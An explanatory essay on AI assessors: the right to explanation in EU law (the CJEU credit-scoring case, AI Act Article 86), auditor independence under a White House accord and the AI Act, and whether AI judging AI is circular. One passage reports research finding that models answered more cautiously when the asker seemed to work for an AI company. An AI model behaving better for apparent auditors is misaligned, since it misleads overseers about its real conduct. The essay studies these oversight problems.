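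The same reasoning could apply to some AI assessors. If a bank nearly always follows the score a second-look model gives an individual applicant, the bank may have to explain that score as well. An AI auditor that only reports how well a scoring system performs overall makes no decision about any one applicant.

### What D&B had to tell CK

The CJEU ruled that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The court reasoned that the right to an explanation exists to help people use their other GDPR rights to contest a fully automated decision and give their own view of it, which they can't do effectively if they don't understand the reasons for it.

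The explanation therefore has to be concise and easy to understand, and make clear which of CK's data the system used. The CJEU said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. An engineer might understand the whole calculation from a formula with 40 terms, but CK would learn nothing useful from it about why she couldn't have a €10 contract. The company has to explain the decision to her even if the system is complex.

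The explanation must be accurate as well as clear. If the Vienna court confirmed that D&B had given the operator a different assessment from the one it showed CK, D&B would have to give her the one the operator received and explain why the two differed.

It is less clear how CK could find out whether an explanation was true. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to check this herself. The CJEU replied that a separate part of the GDPR lets her see her personal data and check that they are correct. It did not say that she must be able to test D&B's account of its method.

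A public authority or court may be better placed to do that, partly because of how the CJEU dealt with trade secrets. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU ruled that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied people access whenever that would compromise a trade secret, instead of requiring the interests to be weighed case by case. An authority with access to the actual model could use an AI auditor to test whether the company's explanation matched the model's behaviour.

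### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III of the Act. These include systems that assess creditworthiness, as the security company usd notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

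Unlike the GDPR right at issue in CK's case, Article 86 isn't limited to fully automated decisions. It can apply when an employee makes the final decision on the basis of an AI system's output. But it has other limits:

- It doesn't cover the systems in point 2 of Annex III, which concerns critical infrastructure.
- EU or national law can create exceptions.
- It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

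Someone in CK's position would therefore gain little from Article 86, since she can already use the GDPR. The research programme AlgoSoc likewise argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because of the existing GDPR right.

Changes to the AI Act's timetable have also made it uncertain whom Article 86 currently helps. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, including the rules on human oversight and the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the regulation didn't postpone. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that obligations the changes don't address keep their original dates. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026.

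In practice, Article 86 may not yet cover any credit-scoring system. The same regulation exempts organisations from the Act's rules on a high-risk system that was on the market or in use before the postponed requirements take effect, unless its design changes significantly on or after that date. The requirements take effect for credit scoring in December 2027, so every scoring system in use in December 2026 is old enough to qualify. Read literally, the exemption applies to Article 86, so a system whose design never changes significantly might never be subject to it. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

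The rules for classifying systems as high-risk are also among those postponed, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so companies have another argument that Article 86 does not yet apply to any system. A court could read the exemption more narrowly, because the regulation's preamble describes it mainly as relief for companies that supply AI systems. For now, someone turned down because of an automated score can rely much more safely on the GDPR, which the July regulation did not amend.

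### Whether a good audit would be enough

Suppose D&B had sent CK an excellent audit report instead of an explanation, and the report showed that an AI auditor had found the scoring system accurate and equal in its treatment of men and women. The report might be a good reason for a phone company to use the system, but it wouldn't satisfy CK's right to an explanation, because it would contain nothing about how the system had used her data.

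Refused applicants need reasons even when an audit has shown that the lender is usually right. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people and an audit finds that 92% of the refusals were correct, perhaps by lending to a random sample of refused applicants and seeing who repaid. The lender should then have accepted about 800 of them. All 10,000 would receive the same audit report, so none of them could use it to tell whether they were among the 800. Even if the audit had found that 99% of refusals were correct, the other 100 people would still need a way to challenge theirs.

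The audit might also have missed part of CK's complaint, which was that the score D&B had shown her didn't fit the operator's decision. An audit could show that the scoring model was accurate without revealing that the company had described a different calculation to its customer.

An explanation of one decision doesn't show whether the lender treats applicants equally. A woman who is told she was refused credit because her income was too low still doesn't know whether the lender accepted men with the same income. Finding that out requires comparing many decisions, as the paired-query audit does. A lender could give every refused applicant a true and understandable reason and still discriminate, so explanations can't replace audits either.

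### A test result that is also a reason

Sometimes one test can serve both purposes. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant called Ana a score of 588, and the bank lends only to people who score at least 600. Its records show an income of €1,900 a month and one missed payment two years ago. A program reruns her application several times, changing one fact each time (the numbers are invented):

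| Change to Ana's application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 588 | Refuse |
| €250 more monthly income | 598 | Refuse |
| €300 more monthly income | 600 | Approve |
| No missed payment | 648 | Approve |
| Address in a neighbouring district | 604 | Approve |
| Listed as a man | 588 | Refuse |

The third row shows that income affects the model's decisions and that, if nothing else changed, Ana would have needed between €2,150 and €2,200 a month to be approved. This is a test result for an auditor, but it also gives Ana a reason for the refusal that she can use.

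Ana could use it to contest the decision. Many Austrian employees receive 14 salary payments a year instead of 12. If the bank took €1,900 from a payslip and overlooked the two extra payments, her average income is 1,900 × 14 / 12, or about €2,217 a month. The program can rerun her application with that figure, and if the model approves it, she has a strong case.

If the bank's figure is right, the result gives her a target but doesn't guarantee approval. Moving to a job that paid €300 more would restart her time with her current employer, which the model might count against her. The bank could also replace the model before she applies again.

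The CJEU said the Vienna court could find an explanation clear enough if it told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which doesn't require looking inside the model. Outcome assessment can therefore provide at least part of the explanation the law requires.

It may not provide all of it. The CJEU gave this only as one option, and a company must still explain the procedure and principles it applied. If the bank told Ana only about the €300, she wouldn't learn that the missed payment had cut her score by 60 points, five times her shortfall. If that payment was someone else's, she would have missed her best argument. She could request her data and find the entry, but she might not realise how much it had lowered her score.

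The bank might also prefer not to mention Ana's address. She would have got the loan with an address in a neighbouring district, which could indicate discrimination if people of different ethnic backgrounds tend to live in the two districts. Telling her only about her income would be truthful, but it would hide the result that most needs investigating. An independent auditor who can query the model is more likely than the bank to report that result.

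### The dispute over what explanations are worth

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that explanations of opaque models provide less than they appear to. They identify three problems, mainly with tools that analyse a model after it has made a prediction.

First, one decision can have several such explanations. Ana's table contains three changes that would each have got her the loan, and combinations of smaller changes might have worked too. Whoever chooses which change to report also determines what she will try to fix. Babic and Cohen conclude that these explanations are often a poor guide to action.

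The explanations are also "insincere-by-design", because a tool can produce a plausible account of an output without identifying what led the model to it. Finally, because the tool constructs its account afterwards, the account can't justify praise or blame. People judge a decision-maker partly by the reasons they acted on, so an account that may not contain those reasons gives Ana no basis for resentment.

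Babic and Cohen, like Rudin, prefer interpretable models, but they expect these to be less accurate in some cases. In *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations*, a review of their article, Price (2025) suggests that the right choice depends on the use. He thinks people need to understand decisions where procedural justice or democratic freedom is at stake, but might accept less understanding in return for better performance from many medical systems. He cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act as a law that favours models people can understand.

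The charge of insincerity, like Rudin's criticism, is weaker against direct queries such as those in Ana's table, because anyone with access can check the results by running her application through the bank's real model again. But the table doesn't settle which of several true answers Ana should receive. It would help to report every small change that reverses the decision, especially changes to facts such as address that may stand in for ethnicity. The list could be long, though, and the CJEU wants explanations to be concise.

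Defenders of a right to explanation mostly argue that people need explanations for practical purposes. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that people who can't see how a decision was made can't detect mistakes or challenge unfair treatment. It quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who observes that what a person needs to see depends on their other legal rights. Someone with a right to correct errors must be able to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination must know which factors counted.

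This shows why explanations would be valuable, but not that the available tools can produce good ones. The CJEU's ruling helps the defenders more on that point. The court required an account of the principles "actually applied", and so demanded the sincerity that Babic and Cohen say these tools lack. A bank that can offer only an approximation from a stand-in model may not meet that standard, so it has a reason to use a model it can explain. The objection is therefore more convincing as a criticism of the tools than of the right, at least for credit scoring, where interpretable models often perform well.

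Another defence rests on consent. In *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025) argue that people can't give fully informed consent to an automated credit decision when the system is opaque, and that an explanation afterwards would complete the process. This is less persuasive, because an explanation given after a refusal is too late to inform consent to that decision. Their evidence that the public wants explanations for refused credit is useful to lawmakers, but it doesn't show that the explanations would be accurate.

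A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2026) proposes that the UK require reasons for every adverse credit decision, whether a person, an AI system or both made it. Such a rule would avoid disputes about whether a decision was fully automated. It would also apply the same standard to loan officers, who can justify a decision afterwards with reasons that had little to do with it.

BEUC expects more from individual explanations than they can usually provide. It suggests that they could reveal whether a system used biased data or lacked proper validation, but Ana's table could not establish either. BEUC's enforcement proposal is more realistic. A consumer would first request an explanation and then, if it suggested that the company had broken the rules, complain to the public authority that supervises AI systems. Ana's result for the neighbouring district would be a good reason to complain, and the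 authority could then test whether the same change reversed refusals for thousands of other applicants.

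## Who gives a human or a machine the authority to judge

If a public authority finds that a company's scoring system discriminates, it can order the company to change the system. An AI auditor might find the same pattern sooner and more reliably, but the company wouldn't have to obey it. The auditor may have *epistemic authority*, the standing to be believed on a question because of greater reliability or knowledge. It lacks *practical authority*, the standing to make a verdict binding, which comes from law, contract, office or consent.

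Suppose a hospital has a model that is better than any of its radiologists at telling whether a spot on a lung scan is cancer. It puts one patient's risk at 85%, and the doctors have good reason to believe the figure. Whether to operate also depends on how the patient weighs a dangerous operation against the chance of a longer life, and the law leaves that choice to the patient. The model may be the best at reading the scan and still have no authority to decide the treatment. Practical authority can also exist without superior knowledge, as when a referee's decision stands even though a replay shows it was wrong.

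### Whether to replace one's own judgement or add to it

Philosophers disagree about what a person should do with an expert's verdict. Lange (2025) applies this debate to machines in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. Defenders of *preemptionism*, including Linda Zagzebski in the case of human experts, think the verdict should replace a person's own reasons. Defenders of the *total-evidence view* think a person should give the verdict heavy weight but consider it alongside those reasons.

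The main argument for preemptionism is the expert's track record. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of scans, the model is right about 90%, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 scans, the results would be:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 720 | 80 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 180 | 20 |

A doctor who always adopts the model's verdict is right 900 times. If she instead follows her own view in a random half of their disagreements, she is right only about 850 times, because the model is right more often than she is.

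But if she stops forming her own view, she loses useful information. When she and the model agree, they are right in 720 of 740 cases, or 97%. When they disagree, the model is right in only 180 of 260, or 69%. She should still side with the model if she has to choose, but the disagreement is a good reason to order a biopsy. If biopsies settled all 260 disagreements correctly, errors would fall from 100 to 20. The benefit would be smaller if she and the model tended to make the same mistakes.

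Lange favours the total-evidence view and thinks the usual objections to preemptionism are stronger for AI. The model may lack a fact the doctor has, such as an old injury that scarred the lung, but its track record can lead her to assume it has taken everything into account. Its mistakes are harder to notice because it shows no hesitation. If it gives only a verdict, a doctor who discards her own reasons has nothing to put in their place. Lange overstates the point about hesitation, since a model can report a risk of 55% instead of 99%, and language models often express doubt. Someone still has to test whether those signals match how often the system is wrong.

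Lange's rule is to defer to a proven system unless one of these conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

This is closer to preemptionism than it first appears, because a doctor who finds none of these problems accepts the verdict. Unlike preemptionism, though, it requires her to keep looking for them. Lange considers this a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values, and expects it to help experts keep their skills.

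That reason is only as good as the person's ability to spot a problem. If the doctor were right about only half the scans, the model would be right 90% of the time whether or not she agreed, so her opinion would add nothing. Lange's case for oversight is therefore weakest for outputs too difficult for people to judge, which is where people most want AI assessors. A person may still notice that a system is working outside the area it was validated for, but any further case for oversight has to rest on who has the right to decide.

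Lange thought in 2025 that few AI systems met the conditions for deference, though some narrow medical imaging systems came close. The auditing agents that investigated the Hugging Face attack would have failed those conditions on recurring errors alone. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) ask for demonstrated competence, claims that others can test, and good intellectual conduct. They work at Google, which sells such systems, but they warn that critical review by people could become obsolete as AI takes over producing knowledge.

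### Raz's test of practical authority

The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed an influential test of practical authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that authority is normally justified when people better follow the reasons that already apply to them by treating its directives as binding than by acting on their own judgement. For example, a hospital's dosing rules have authority over a junior doctor if following them would lead her to better doses than working out each one herself. The same rules might have no authority over a specialist who knows more than the people who wrote them.

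This test seems to favour accurate machines. If a model chose treatments that served patients' aims better than their own choices did, patients would apparently have to obey it. Raz avoids this conclusion by adding a second condition, that getting the decision right must matter more than making it oneself. People have a strong interest in deciding for themselves whether to have surgery, for example.

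An AI company deciding whether to release a dangerous model has a much weaker claim of this kind, because most of the people at risk don't work there. Raz's second condition may therefore not protect the company's freedom to decide. A sufficiently reliable assessor, human or machine, could meet his test for authority over the release.

Critics such as the philosopher Stephen Darwall object that better results do not by themselves give anyone a right to decide. Suppose a man would have more money for retirement if he followed his neighbour's investment instructions. He may be foolish to ignore her, but he does not wrong her, and she has no right to demand that he obey.

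The objection is convincing when applied to AI assessors. Two auditing agents could each be more reliable than a company's managers and still reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Raz's test might then support following either agent rather than the managers, without settling which agent the company must obey. Reliability is a good reason to appoint an assessor, but the appointment still has to be made by someone with the right to make it.

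### Auditors under the White House accord

In the United States, the companies make that appointment themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed an accord on the most advanced AI models. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers of checks:

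1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in areas such as hacking and biological threats.
2. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the monitoring works as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

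The external auditor judges the company's controls, not whether a model is safe to release. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own directors, and the accord gives no outsider the power to stop a release. The companies also gave no outside body the power to approve, pay or dismiss the auditor, so they can keep those powers.

Trump called the accord with major AI developers "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Duball also reports that Trump defended self-policing partly because such complex models are very hard for outsiders to examine. That difficulty is a reason to give outsiders better access and more expertise, and it doesn't show that the companies should have final authority.

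*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to set standards for their internal controls in January. They may therefore hire people to check the controls before deciding what the controls must achieve. The "critical areas" to monitor were also not fully defined, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (IT之家, 2026). A company that misses the deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

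Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule requiring it. Her objection is still sound, because under the accord a company could hire a firm that helped design the controls, give it a narrow list of things to check and publish a favourable report.

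More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed stricter terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published eleven days before the accord. Under these terms, AI companies would not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Evaluators would have direct access to the company's board, control over what they publish apart from limited redactions, and funding that continues after an unwelcome result. Many of the signatories run evaluation organisations, so they too have an interest in the outcome.

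Banning payment for particular findings is not enough, because a company can pay a flat fee and then not rehire a critical auditor. Secure funding would reduce this pressure better than a promise of impartiality. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no such fee at stake, but OpenAI still controlled their access and supplied the AI they used.

Daily contact can also compromise an auditor. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place outside evaluators inside the company. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, expects auditors to find it harder to criticise staff they join for Friday drinks. But he also insists that auditors need access to people more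 than to documents, and keeping auditors out of the building would limit that access.

An official role can make an auditor's evidence less reliable. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person asking appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but they suggest that a recognised auditor could see better behaviour than ordinary users do.

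### Assessment bodies and human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives some assessors power over whether a company can sell a system. A *notified body* is an organisation that a national authority has approved to check whether products meet EU rules. Where the Act requires such a check, a company can't lawfully sell its system without the body's certificate. The chain of appointment differs from the accord's in several ways:

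| | White House accord | Notified bodies under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the assessor** | The company | Usually the company, from approved bodies |
| **Who pays** | No rule, so normally the company | The company, through fees |
| **Who approves the assessor** | Nobody outside the company | A national authority |
| **Who can remove the assessor** | The company | The company can apply elsewhere next time; the authority can withdraw its approval |
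| **What a bad verdict does** | Goes to the company's board committee | Blocks the certificate, subject to appeal |

Article 31 of the Act also requires notified bodies to be independent of the companies they assess and of those companies' competitors. These bodies can't help design the systems or offer consultancy that would compromise their judgement. A company still pays for its own assessment, as under the accord, but an approved body risks losing its approval if it is too lenient.

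Among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, the Act provides for these bodies to assess only biometric systems, and even the makers of those systems can sometimes assess themselves if they follow official standards. Makers of credit-scoring and hiring systems check their own compliance and need no outside approval before selling a system, though they answer to public authorities afterwards.

Large general-purpose models come under separate rules. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate such a model and appoint independent experts to do the work. Under Article 93, the Commission can then act on the experts' findings by requiring the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

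The Act also requires human oversight. Article 14 requires that people be able to interpret a high-risk system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. The July 2026 changes postponed these duties for Annex III systems until December 2027.

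Article 14 gives a person the power to overrule the machine, but that power doesn't improve the person's judgment. The doctor who overrode the model in half of their disagreements had this power and made 50 more mistakes by using it. Competence and training therefore matter as much as the power to intervene.

A second-look model that scores loan applicants counts as high-risk, but an AI system that only audits other AI systems does not, so Article 14 doesn't require anyone to oversee it. The organisation that relies on the auditor's findings has to decide how closely to check them.

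### Bills in the US Congress

Campaign groups want Congress to take the choice of standards away from AI companies. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others asked for government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). A bill requiring outside audits had cleared a House committee by then, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it had not reached the House floor.

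Three stronger proposals were before Congress in early December, and none was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release.
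- The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, but would rely on independent verification organisations for the testing.
- The FRONTIER Act would also rely on such organisations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

All three separate the authority to test a model from the authority to block it. Under MONITOR and FRONTIER, much would depend on who selected and paid the verification organisations, because one that relied on fees from the companies it tested would face the same pressure as an auditor under the accord. Government evaluators would avoid that pressure but would still be subject to politics, because the president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at will.

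### Where an AI could supply evidence and where it could decide

An AI system could supply evidence at almost every stage of these arrangements. It could monitor a model for the company, search transcripts for the external auditor, test a biometric system for a notified body or run experiments for a government evaluator. Neither the accord nor the AI Act reserves this work for people.

None of these arrangements, however, lets an AI system issue the binding verdict in its own name, which fits the Etzionis' view that people should keep the final say. A notified body must have legal personality, which an AI system lacks. The Commission and the Commerce Secretary hold public office. The accord's committees consist of company directors, and Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires directors to be natural persons.

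Organisations can still let an AI's output decide a case. EU data protection law allows fully automated decisions with serious effects if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. A lender may therefore let a model refuse a loan without an employee reading the application. When the lender relies on contract or consent, it must let the applicant ask for human intervention and contest the result. The model's output takes effect because the lender has chosen to act on it, and the lender can stop doing so.

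An AI company could delegate in a similar way by letting an auditing agent block a release until a person had reviewed its findings. This would be much safer than letting the agent approve releases, because a mistaken block would delay the release for a review, while a mistaken approval could put a dangerous model into use without anyone having looked at it. The company would need enough reviewers, though, or staff under pressure to release might start lifting every block.

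Someone also has to decide what the assessor should look for. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future costs instead of medical need. Health systems had historically spent less on Black patients than on White patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

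An AI auditor that checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs could have accurately rated it excellent. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want audits to record who chose a system's objective, what alternatives they considered and who can challenge the choice. An AI could show that cost was a poor measure of need, but deciding that extra care should go to the sickest patients is a choice about what the health system is for. An assessor doesn't gain any special right to make that choice by being more accurate.

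### Who answers for a wrong verdict

An AI assessor can't pay damages or lose a professional licence, so someone else has to answer for its mistakes. Suppose an audit firm uses an auditing agent to check a company's controls. The agent misses a serious fault, the firm signs a favourable report, and the company's model later breaks into a hospital's computers. The company chose to release the model, and the firm chose to trust the agent. The agent's developer may share the blame if it exaggerated how well the agent worked.

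American law doesn't yet divide this responsibility clearly. Duball notes that liability is hard to assess without concrete rules, and describes a class action over the Hugging Face attack in which the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defence for OpenAI. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability would give companies a reason to prefer an auditor that found faults over one that missed them.

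The same problem arises when the assessor is human. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the CJEU ruled that national law determines when patients can claim compensation from a notified body for such failures. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state covers them, but it doesn't fully settle when they must pay.

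An audit firm's responsibility should depend partly on what its staff could have checked. Staff can compare an AI agent's accusation with the transcript, so the firm has little excuse for repeating a false one. A finding that nothing went wrong is much harder to check, as in the Hugging Face investigation, but the firm can still fairly be held responsible for testing the agent on models with known faults and for reporting how many of them the agent missed. Using an AI would then change what counts as careful work, but it would not remove anyone's duty to do that work.

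Responsibility also requires someone to act on the findings. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that audits produce information that courts, regulators or the public must use, but don't guarantee accountability. If a board committee under the accord received an accurate warning and responded badly, the directors would be at fault.

### Where human assessors get their authority

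Human assessors have to earn their authority. Patients trust a radiologist because she has trained for years, passed examinations and built up a record. Her licence and the hospital's appointment give her the right to report on scans, and a patient who doubts her report can ask for a second opinion. Nobody needs to know how her brain recognises a tumour, although colleagues can ask her to point to what she saw.

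Human auditors of AI often have less to support their authority. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, which few outside organisations could afford. An AI auditor's record may be better documented, because researchers can test it on hundreds of models with planted faults, while almost nobody has measured how many faults human auditors miss.

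Financial auditing shows how people can add the missing parts. American public companies still pay their own auditors, but after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, a 2002 law made an independent committee of the board responsible for choosing them. It also created a public body to register, inspect and discipline audit firms. The accord copies the board committee but not the public body, which is the part that could remove a bad auditor from the profession.

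The same arrangements could cover a firm that uses AI. A public body could test the firm's auditing agent on faults the firm had never seen, approve it for particular kinds of model, and withdraw approval when a new version performed worse. Appeals would be harder to arrange. A patient who asks for a second opinion normally sees a different doctor, but a company or member of the public who challenged an agent's verdict would gain little if the firm ran the same agent again. The appeal would have to go to people, or to an assessor unlikely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

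## Whether AI judging AI is circular

Critics often call AI auditing circular, but they use the word for two different objections. The first is that auditing leads to an infinite regress. If nobody should trust an AI system until something has assessed it, nobody should trust the assessor until something has assessed that too, and so on. The second is that the support for an assessor is truly circular, because it comes only from the assessor itself or from systems much like it.

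The regress and circularity objections need different answers. A regress stops once it reaches a check that people already have good reason to trust. Adding any number of assessors of the same kind does not remove circularity.

A regress can also turn into a circle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes an ancient sceptical argument called the problem of the criterion. To trust a source, you must first know that it is reliable. You can only learn that from another source, whose reliability you must learn from a third. Your sources are finite, so eventually you return to one you have already used. With AI this could happen quickly, because a few companies make the most capable models.

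### A gauge checked only against its own readings

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave a well-known example of circular reasoning, which Titelbaum goes through step by step in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne doesn't know whether her car's gas gauge works, though it does. One day it reads "full", so she concludes that the tank is full. Since the reading matches that conclusion, she also concludes that the gauge was right this time. She repeats this every day for a month, counts 30 correct readings and no mistakes, and infers that the gauge is reliable.

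Her conclusion is true and each step looks harmless, but she has learned nothing about the gauge. Titelbaum calls her procedure a "no-lose investigation". If the gauge works, she ends up believing that it does, and if it is broken, nothing she does could reveal the fault. An investigation can support a conclusion only if it could also have counted against it. A king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man faces the same problem if he orders the jester to describe his conquests and to invent some if he has none. He will hear stories in either case, so he learns nothing from them.

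Roxanne could instead lower a dipstick into the tank, because the dipstick might show a different level. Titelbaum points out that philosophers have said little about what makes such a check independent. For AI assessors, a workable answer is that a check is more independent the more likely it is to come out differently if the assessor is wrong.

A company that has a copy of its AI judge review the judge's grades does only slightly better than Roxanne. The review can expose inconsistent grades, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

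### Alston on trusting the senses

Alston (1986) asked in *Epistemic Circularity* whether people can avoid this problem even with their own senses. The natural way to show that sense perception is reliable is to collect many beliefs based on it and count how many are true. But checking those beliefs requires more perception. To confirm that there is a goldfinch outside the window, someone has to look. Using a camera doesn't avoid this, because someone still has to look at the photographs or read the instrument that analyzes them.

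Alston called this *epistemic circularity*. Anyone who puts forward the premises is already relying in practice on the conclusion that perception is reliable. The argument isn't logically circular, though, because that conclusion isn't one of the premises.

Alston thought a circular argument for trusting your eyes could still justify its conclusion. Suppose that seeing a tree justifies you in believing there is a tree, provided you have no strong reason for doubt, and that you don't first have to justify trusting your eyes. The argument's premises are then justified, and they can support its conclusion. Alston thought that requiring the extra justification first would start an endless regress. If seeing the tree isn't enough until you have justified trusting your eyes, then seeing it together with that justification shouldn't be enough until you have justified trusting the combination. If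 you have to stop somewhere, you may as well accept that seeing the tree is enough. He accepted that a circular argument cannot rationally persuade someone who truly doubts the source, because that person will doubt the premises as well.

Vogel and another philosopher, Richard Fumerton, think the problem is more fundamental. Roxanne's reasoning is bad even though nobody in her story needs persuading. They treat this as an objection to *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, because her reasoning seems acceptable under that theory. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) replies that modest restrictions on such reasoning are enough to block the objection. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues, against Alston, that letting circular arguments justify their conclusions has worse consequences than he realised.

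People choosing an AI auditor don't need to settle this dispute, because Alston's defence doesn't help them decide which sources deserve trust. He later conceded, in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a crystal-ball gazer could defend crystal balls in the same way. If the balls are reliable, a record compiled by consulting them will show it.

Alston's definition of a *basic source* is more useful here. A source is basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that same source. He thought perception, memory and reasoning were plausible examples. An AI judge is not basic as long as people can check its verdicts some other way, so a company that checks its judge only against a sister model is reasoning in a circle it could have avoided. The circularity is unavoidable only for outputs that nobody can check any other way, and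 the strong form of the argument against explanation relies on AI assessors for exactly those outputs.

### What a second AI's approval is worth

A short calculation shows when one AI's approval of another is evidence. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, so any one answer has an 80% chance of being right. A judge approves 95% of the right answers. The value of its approval then depends on how many of the 200 wrong answers it also approves:

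| | Approves 10% of wrong answers | Approves 60% of wrong answers | Approves 95% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 760 | 760 | 760 |
| Wrong answers approved | 20 | 120 | 190 |
| Chance that an approved answer is right | 97.4% | 86.4% | 80% |

A judge whose mistakes mostly differ from the system's might approve 10% of the wrong answers, and its approval would then raise the chance that an answer is right from 80% to about 97%. If the judge shares many of the system's errors and approves 60% of the wrong answers, its approval raises that chance to only about 86%. A judge that approves right and wrong answers equally often is like Roxanne's gauge, and its approval leaves that chance at 80%.

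The same result follows from multiplying odds. Before the verdict, the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. Approval multiplies those odds by the ratio of the judge's approval rate for right answers to its approval rate for wrong ones. That ratio is 9.5 for the most discriminating judge, which raises the odds to 38 to 1. It is about 1.6 for the judge with shared errors, which raises them to about 6 to 1.

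So approval from a related AI has some value despite the charge of circularity, because the judge with shared errors still catches 80 of the 200 wrong answers. But someone who mistakes this judge for the better one will expect fewer than 3% of the approved answers to be wrong, when almost 14% are.

Adding another judge helps only if it can catch wrong answers that the first judge approved. An exact copy of the first judge would approve the same 880 answers, so the chance that an approved answer is correct would stay at 86.4%. A judge with the better approval rates, and with errors independent of the first judge's, would raise that chance to more than 98%.

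A company cannot tell from approval rates alone which kind of judge it has, but it can find out with a small outside check in which experts mark 100 randomly chosen answers. The experts should find about 20 wrong ones. The discriminating judge would approve about two of those and the judge with shared errors about 12, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

The test must use wrong answers that the system itself gave, because invented mistakes may not include the ones the judge would also make. The experts only need to be clearly better than the judge at recognising the system's mistakes. They can be imperfect, and no better assessor has to certify them. The test therefore avoids circularity wherever experts can still mark the answers.

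### Reliability instead of transparency

Computational reliabilism offers a more general way to stop the regress. It bases trust in an opaque system on evidence that the system is reliable. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed this approach for computer simulations.

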